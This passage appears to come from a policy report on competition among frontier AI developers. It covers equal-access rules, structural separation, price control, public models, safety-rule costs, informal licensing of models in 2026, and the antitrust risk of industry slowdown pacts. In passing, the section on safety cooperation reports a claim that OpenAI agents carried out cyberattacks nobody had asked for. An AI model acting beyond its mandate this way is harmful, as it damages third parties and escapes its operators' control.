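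A regulator could require the developer's assistant to be profitable when charged the same $60 for the model that outsiders pay. Telephone regulators used this kind of test. The developer would have to keep separate accounts for its model and its assistant, and the regulator would have to check how the developer divided shared costs such as staff and computing power.

Ramzanali and Rajan would also bar developers from giving affiliated companies first claim on scarce computing power, and from using confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that customer. An auditor could check compliance with the second ban by examining who inside the company had opened the customer's records. But a developer could favour its own assistant without leaving such a trace, by training its model to work especially well with the assistant and then selling every customer the same model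 at the same price and speed. To object, a regulator would have to say how the developer should have trained the model.

### Separation and common standards

Structural separation avoids most of these measurements, because the regulator only has to check what a company owns. Narechania and Sitaraman think it is easier to enforce than equal-access rules, which often depend on complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they rely on. They suggest separating cloud computing from models and applications. Cloud companies would then sell computing power as a commodity and have no models of their own to favour.

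Such a rule would have to specify whether shares count as ownership. Narechania and Sitaraman describe the 1906 railroad law as covering goods from any company in which a railroad had a stake, but in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that owning shares in a mining company did not alone count as a stake. If an AI rule were interpreted the same way, Microsoft could keep its 27 percent of OpenAI.

Separation could also weaken competition among models. Google pays for its frontier models partly out of its other businesses, and a separate Google model company would have to raise that money from investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Separating models from applications would be harder still, since ChatGPT is largely a way to type questions to a model. Separating cloud computing from models would be easier, though OpenAI and Anthropic now sell enough computing power to be among the largest cloud providers.

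The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre that Sitaraman directs, has published a plan for Congress to consider after an AI crash. According to the centre's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the plan includes "a Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Companies that needed a rescue would be less able to resist a break-up.

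Narechania and Sitaraman also propose common standards to make switching easier. If every developer accepted queries in the same format, a business could move from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting its software, much as phone customers can keep their number when they change company. The business might still need to adjust instructions that worked well with the old model. A regulator could easily test whether developers accepted the common format.

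They also propose that competing developers train a shared model while each keeps its own users' data. This would stop the leader from using its larger user base to build a better model. The benefit would be small if Goldstein and Salib are right that user data no longer matters much. Developers would also have less reason to improve a model that their rivals received too.

### Setting a price for a model

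To apply the rate-of-return formula to a model, suppose a developer spends $2 billion on development, pays $2 to produce each million tokens, and sells 1,000 trillion tokens a year. If the regulator permits a 10 percent return on unrecovered development costs, that return adds about 10 cents per million tokens.

| Time before a new model replaces it | Development cost per million tokens | Permitted price per million tokens |
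|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $4 | $6.10 |
| 12 months | $2 | $4.10 |
| 24 months | $1 | $3.10 |

The permitted price depends mostly on how long the model will keep selling, which nobody knows at launch. If the regulator assumes 24 months and a rival makes the model obsolete after six, the developer recovers only $500 million of its $2 billion. If the regulator assumes six months and the model sells steadily for 24, customers pay $8 billion toward the same $2 billion. An electricity regulator could correct such a mistake in the next review because the same customers would still be using the same wires, but AI customers could move to another developer instead of paying off an old model.

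The $2 billion is also uncertain. Developers spend much of their research money on failed experiments and on methods they use in several models. A regulator could divide that cost among the models in many defensible ways, as with the cost of telephone wires that carried both local and long-distance calls.

Price reviews would also be too slow. A utility price review often takes most of a year. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was cheaper and more capable than o3, less than four months after o3, so a review might have finished after o3's price no longer mattered to customers.

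Tokens are also a poor unit for price control. If the permitted price is $10 per million tokens and a model uses 50,000 to fix a piece of software, the job costs 50 cents. If the next model reasons at greater length and uses 100,000, the same job costs $1. A regulator could instead set a price for each completed job, but it would then have to define the job and judge whether the model had done it properly.

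A price cap that falls by a fixed percentage each year would avoid cost reviews, but the regulator would have to guess the percentage. The price of a given capability has recently fallen by about 70 percent a year. If the regulator required only 50 percent, the cap would be almost three times too high after two years. For the newest models, whose prices have followed no steady trend, requiring a 70 percent fall could be ruinous.

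Cloud computing suits price control better, because an hour on a particular chip is a standard product. To set the price, the regulator would still have to decide how long chips last. If a chip and its share of the building cost $40,000 and the chip runs constantly, the cost is about 76 cents an hour over six years, or $1.52 over three. Price control could still be useful if a few cloud companies came to control the market, but they don't now.

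### The innovation objection

Goldstein and Salib argue that price and quality rules would be especially harmful in AI because developers need the prospect of high profits to keep improving their models. They draw on a theory by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In this theory, a firm does research to replace the current leader, earns high profits for a while, and then loses them when another firm makes something better.

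A lead that earns a profit of π a year is worth about π/(r + λ), where r is the interest rate and λ is the average number of times a year that a rival overtakes the leader. Suppose a lead earns $6 billion a year, the interest rate is 10 percent, and leads last six months on average, so λ is 2. The lead is worth about $2.9 billion, so a developer would spend $2.5 billion to win it. If a price cap cuts the annual profit to $4 billion, the lead is worth about $1.9 billion and the developer would not spend that much.

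If a lead lasted two years instead, it would be worth $10 billion without the cap and $6.7 billion with it, and the developer would proceed either way. Price control therefore does the most damage when leads are short, as they have been in AI. It would do less damage if one firm pulled far ahead, which is also when customers would need price control most.

Goldstein and Salib go further and suggest that the current number of AI developers may be close to ideal, with enough competition to push them to innovate and enough profit to reward them. Their theory doesn't show that the number is close to ideal. In Aghion and Howitt's original model, firms can do too much research because part of a new leader's profit is taken from the old leader. A developer might spend $2.5 billion on a slightly better model mainly to take customers from a rival, with little benefit to the public.

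Their other argument applies whatever the ideal amount of research is. Under utility regulation, they say, officials either set quality standards for a protected company or choose among companies' promises. Leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI, so they think it is better to let many companies make large bets and see which succeed. The long delays that regulators imposed on voice mail and mobile telephones support this concern.

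However, Goldstein and Salib mainly object to the government accepting one dominant firm and controlling its price and quality. Narechania and Sitaraman mention price setting as one option, but most of their rules aim to make competition easier. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that such rules fit their analysis better, so the two sides disagree more about price control than about equal access.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that their critics also overlook innovation by the businesses that use AI. Investors may refuse to fund a startup if a dominant supplier could copy its product or cut it off. Narechania and Sitaraman point to the internet, where online services grew with the help of rules that kept telephone line owners from controlling them. The comparison works well for cloud computing, which resembles the lines, but less well for models, which are improving quickly, whereas the lines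 changed slowly.

Ramzanali and Rajan add that frequent changes of leader may not protect customers. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each new leader exploits its position for a few months before another replaces it. Cheaper models would not much help a business that needs the best one.

### Whom may a developer refuse?

Utilities usually have to serve everyone who pays, and an electricity company has little reason to ask what a customer will do with the power. AI developers sometimes have good reason to ask. The Jacobin article that calls for utility regulation also quotes an April 2025 OpenAI safety report, which warned that OpenAI's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

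Railroads are a precedent for combining a duty to serve customers with safety rules. American freight railroads generally have to carry dangerous chemicals such as chlorine when a customer makes a reasonable request, and federal officials set safety rules for the tank cars. A railroad can't refuse a customer simply because it decides the customer is too risky. AI has few comparable public rules, so each developer writes its own and may be tempted to find a safety reason for refusing a competitor.

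Ramzanali and Rajan's sample law tries to allow for safety by not requiring developers to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on government sanctions lists. But its clause on abuse is badly worded. Under that clause, nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". This excuses developers from guarding against abuse, when the clause presumably should let them refuse abusers. A developer could still argue that a refusal was reasonable, but it might hesitate to refuse if it expected to defend each refusal in court.

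Refusals would also affect many honest customers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are malicious, and its screening catches nearly all of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 honest customers to catch at most ten malicious ones. A large bank could quickly clear up the mistake, but a three-person startup might go out of business first. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that the government could make developers liable for misuse, which would push them to screen customers, or require users of powerful models to be licensed. They concede that such measures could make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

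Equal access could mean applying the same published safety test to every customer, including the developer's own products and the companies it has invested in. A developer could suspend a suspicious account at once, and an outside reviewer with technical staff could then decide within days whether the suspicion was justified. A regulator could also check whether the developer refuses competitors more often than other customers with similar records.

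Training on a model's answers would be a harder case. Suppose an American rival pays the normal price for millions of answers and uses them to build a cheaper model. If the developer then refused to sell to it, the developer could say it was protecting its research, and the rival could say it was being punished for competing. A rule that forced the developer to keep selling would help followers catch up and lower prices, but it would shorten the lead that paid for the research. The sample law does not settle this, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether the refusal was reasonable.

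## What else could governments do?

Governments could undo the ties between cloud companies and AI developers, pay for computing or models, or take shares in the companies. Several of these measures would give buyers more choice, but none would remove the research costs that keep the number of frontier developers small. Safety rules add little to a large developer's costs. They threaten competition more when officials apply them in secret or when the rules stop trailing developers from publishing their models.

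Each response assumes a different cause of concentration.

| Response | Cause it assumes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Undo mergers and shareholdings | Deals between companies | DuPont's shares in General Motors, 1961 |
| Separate cloud computing from models | One owner at several layers | Railroads and their coal mines, 1906 |
| Public computing or a public model | The cost of chips and training | Public wheat breeding |
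| Support open-weight models | Knowledge that rivals can't get | AT&T's patents, 1956 |
| Public ownership | A service that private owners can't run profitably or fairly | Conrail, 1976 |
| Wait | An advantage that will fade | Farm consolidation |

### Mergers, shareholdings and separation

American antitrust law covers partial purchases as well as full mergers. DuPont once owned 23 percent of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake was illegal because DuPont could use it to steer General Motors' purchases, and in 1961 it ordered DuPont to sell. Microsoft similarly owns 27 percent of OpenAI and sells it computing power.

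Sharma argues that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is exactly what the section on minority holdings in the 2023 merger guidelines was meant to cover. Sharma adds that when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives gave their views on who should sit on the board.

The case is weaker than it was, because OpenAI now has a larger contract with Oracle than with Microsoft. Selling the shares would also leave the supply contracts in place, and these tie developers to their suppliers more tightly than the shares do. Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft its minimum payments if none of them owned any shares. Enforcement could make the existing developers more independent, but it would not create new ones. It might also make raising money harder for small developers, since cloud companies are among the few investors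 able to supply billions of dollars.

By July 2026 the FTC was reportedly examining Microsoft's AI and cloud practices. The European Commission had concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, and Britain's competition authority concluded the same in March 2025. Both let the partnership stand. Merger rules that depend on control are poorly suited to deals that combine a minority stake with a large supply contract.

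Separating cloud computing from models would go further, though Google's models could lose their funding. In the United States this remains a proposal, and Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* combines it with rules on equal access. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The act mostly regulates behaviour and allows a break-up only after systematic violations.

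Akimitsu points out that some of the most concentrated layers are in foreign or state hands, where antitrust law has little power, so governments have to use export controls and industrial policy instead. That is true of ASML, TSMC and Chinese gallium refiners, but not of Nvidia, which is American. Akimitsu also finds that the concentration in minerals comes from refining, not geology. Gallium, for instance, is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it if they paid for the plants. Sitaraman warns that public money for chipmaking should not go only to the companies that already dominate it.

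### Public computing and public models

A government can buy chips and lend them to researchers and startups, or it can train a model and let anyone use it. Sitaraman's main argument for public cloud computing is that government agencies may pay more and wait longer if only three companies can bid for a contract.

Public computing on current budgets would not produce a rival to the leading AI companies. The EU plans seven "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). Anthropic owes its suppliers more than twice that in a single year. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in 2024 that gives researchers computing time.

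A public model that stayed a year behind the frontier would be far cheaper. In Matsuoka's scenario, a training run that matches the previous frontier costs roughly $40 million. Experiments and staff would multiply that cost, and the government would have to pay again for each new model. Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025, though it was well behind the best commercial models.

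Universities with public wheat breeding programmes kept developing varieties that farmers could plant without buying from a large seed company. A public AI model could likewise limit what private developers charge for routine work, but it would do little for a business that needs the newest model. Its budget would also depend on politicians, who may lose interest before the next generation of models arrives.

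### Support for open-weight models

Governments have sometimes forced a dominant company to share its inventions. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, and to charge no royalties for most of them. A comparable rule for AI might make developers publish older models, but existing policy is milder. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and the EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk".

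The main weakness of using open models to promote competition is that nobody can undo a release. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, though export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. If a closed model turns out to help people build weapons, its owner can change it or switch it off. A government that wants open models for competition may therefore want to keep the most dangerous ones closed.

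U.S. Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, according to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections.

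### Public ownership

Congress created Conrail after most of the large railroads in the north-east went bankrupt, and the company began running their lines in 1976. It lost money for years and cost the government billions of dollars. It became profitable in the 1980s, after Congress loosened railroad regulation, and the government sold its shares to investors in 1987. Public ownership kept the trains running, but Conrail's recovery also depended on closing lines and setting prices more freely.

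A rescue after an AI crash could follow the same course. A government might also buy shares in healthy companies, as the United States did in August 2025 when it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Sharma opposes similar stakes in AI companies, arguing that investors should bear their own losses and that public money would inflate the bubble.

Owning shares in a company also gives a government a reason to protect it. If a government owned 10 percent of a developer whose profits rose by $5 billion after a rival left the market, its share of the gain would be $500 million. The same government would decide whether to sue the developer, test its models or buy from it. But taxpayers would share in the profits, which matters if AI shifts income from workers to owners. In late 2026, U.S. government stakes in the leading developers were only an idea.

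### Waiting

The American government mostly waited while farms consolidated, and many farms survived because even a large one was tiny compared with the market. The government took the same approach to beef packing, but that industry became concentrated within fifteen years. Waiting is a good policy when the advantages of scale run out while firms are still small compared with the market, which does not seem true of frontier AI.

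Governments could also wait before regulating. OpenAI lost its lead to Anthropic in 2026 without any government order, and rules designed around OpenAI's dominance would now target the wrong company. Waiting becomes riskier if automated research starts to widen the leader's advantage, or if developers sign contracts that last for years. Governments can reduce that risk by collecting figures on revenue, computing power and the use of AI in research while they wait, so that they notice if the lead stops changing hands.

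### What safety rules cost

Many safety rules cost a company about the same amount however much it sells. Suppose testing, audits and reports cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 20 percent of revenue for a company that sells $100 million a year, but 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its recent annual revenue rate of $68 billion.

For this reason New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). For a developer at that threshold, the hypothetical $20 million would be 4 percent of revenue. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has also repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier, according to an article on the legal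 website Lawfare.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer with rich investors and few customers could build a powerful model and stay exempt. The EU uses computing power instead, and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold can cover a developer with no revenue, but as training methods improve, models below it may become as capable as earlier models above it. A draft House bill from June 2026 names the developers it would regulate. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. A list of names is clear, but it needs updating whenever a new company reaches the frontier.

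With sensible thresholds, compliance costs should have almost no effect on the number of frontier developers. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training, a rule that costs $20 million a year to follow raises its fixed cost by 0.2 percent. Under Sutton's formula, that increase lowers the number of firms the market can support by about 0.1 percent.

Critics worry more about rules that would block a release. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to stop dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation and compares the plan to drug companies writing approval rules so burdensome that generics never reach the market.

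The comparison is most convincing for open-weight models, which resemble generic drugs. They hold down prices, but they could fail a test that a private model would pass, because their developers often have little money and can't enforce safeguards after release. Anthropic would benefit if open-weight models disappeared. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading developers to write the test, even if the danger is real.

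### Has the United States started licensing models?

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary framework for testing powerful models. It states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans.

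Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and OpenAI received approval for a general release on 8 July.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could safely treat a government request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company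 had to do to get approval.

Others described the order as mild. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as timid for an administration that had considered approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praises it for rejecting formal licensing, but raises concerns about the government choosing "trusted partners". Both respond to the text of the order, and CEI's was written on the day the order appeared, before the export controls. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order disclaims licensing but builds the benchmark that a licensing system would need.

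Conner's description fits what happened to the most capable models in June and July. But the system lacks the protections a normal licence gives applicants, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration finished the framework in August and did not publish it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing to publish it.

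The secrecy could do more harm to competition than the testing. If a lead lasts six months, a 30-day wait that applies to only one developer takes up a sixth of it. Companies with good contacts in Washington can find out what officials want, while newcomers have to guess. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The trusted partners also receive new models before their competitors do. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and court review.

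The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects to any approval agency. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares such an agency to the state offices that issue driving licences and predicts that models would wait in long queues and China would gain an advantage. But the government held back two companies' models without an agency, so the choice may be between open rules and improvised ones.

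Since August 2026, EU law has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

### Safety cooperation or a cartel?

Developers say that competition makes AI more dangerous, because a company that stops to fix a problem loses customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Altman said OpenAI would match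 the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint promise to stop developing products looks like an agreement to limit output, one of the clearest violations. Safety may not be a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

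The legal risk depends on how a pause works. A company that stops on its own breaks no law but achieves little. If each company separately hires the same auditor, who tells them all when to stop, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement with penalties. The formal agreement would be the most likely to hold, but its terms would also be the strongest evidence against the companies in court. Companies that lose must pay three times the damage they caused. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of such cases may also discourage more modest cooperation, such as testing one another's models or sharing accident reports.

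Four consumers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. Their complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. It relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that certain talks would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint cites both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It does not allege that their safety concerns are false.

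Sutton's model shows why critics suspect that a slowdown agreement would work as a cartel. In the earlier example, five developers share a market of 400, and each spends 16 on development and breaks even. If all five agreed to spend 4 and kept their customers, each would make a profit of 12, and customers would get worse models for the same money. Newcomers would soon enter for a share of that profit, so the agreement would last only if something kept them out. A slowdown agreement is therefore most suspicious when the same companies also support licences or limits on open-weight models.

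Without such barriers, a slowdown could weaken the leaders, because followers that kept working at their old pace would narrow the six-month gap. This is also why safety advocates doubt that an agreement among a few American companies would be enough.

Critics also distrust the AI companies themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

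Congress has considered narrower antitrust exemptions. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would let developers share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

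Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. The Justice Department already does this through business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. A letter can cover joint testing without covering a freeze on new products. It does not stop private lawsuits like the one filed in September. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

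The railroad precedent doesn't fully support either side. Congress was right to distrust executives who wanted the government to enforce their pools, but the bans on pools and rate agreements pushed many railroads into common ownership, which ended competition between them more completely than the pools and agreements had.

A law that limited every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Congress could then set the speed limit and apply it to companies that would not have joined a voluntary agreement.

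### Is a small number of developers safer?

Inspectors can watch three developers more closely than thirty. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance a year of a serious accident, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 6 percent with three developers and 45 percent with thirty. A slowdown is also easier to negotiate and verify among three developers.

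The calculation leaves out how much damage each accident does. If most businesses, hospitals and government offices relied on one model, a hidden flaw could affect all of them at once, and they would have no other model to switch to. Rival developers also find faults in each other's systems, and they could help resist a company that misused its own system.

A government can oversee an industry more easily when it has few companies, but it can also abuse its power over them more easily. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other, or that holds back one company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. With three developers, an administration could control every frontier model in the country through a few private requests.
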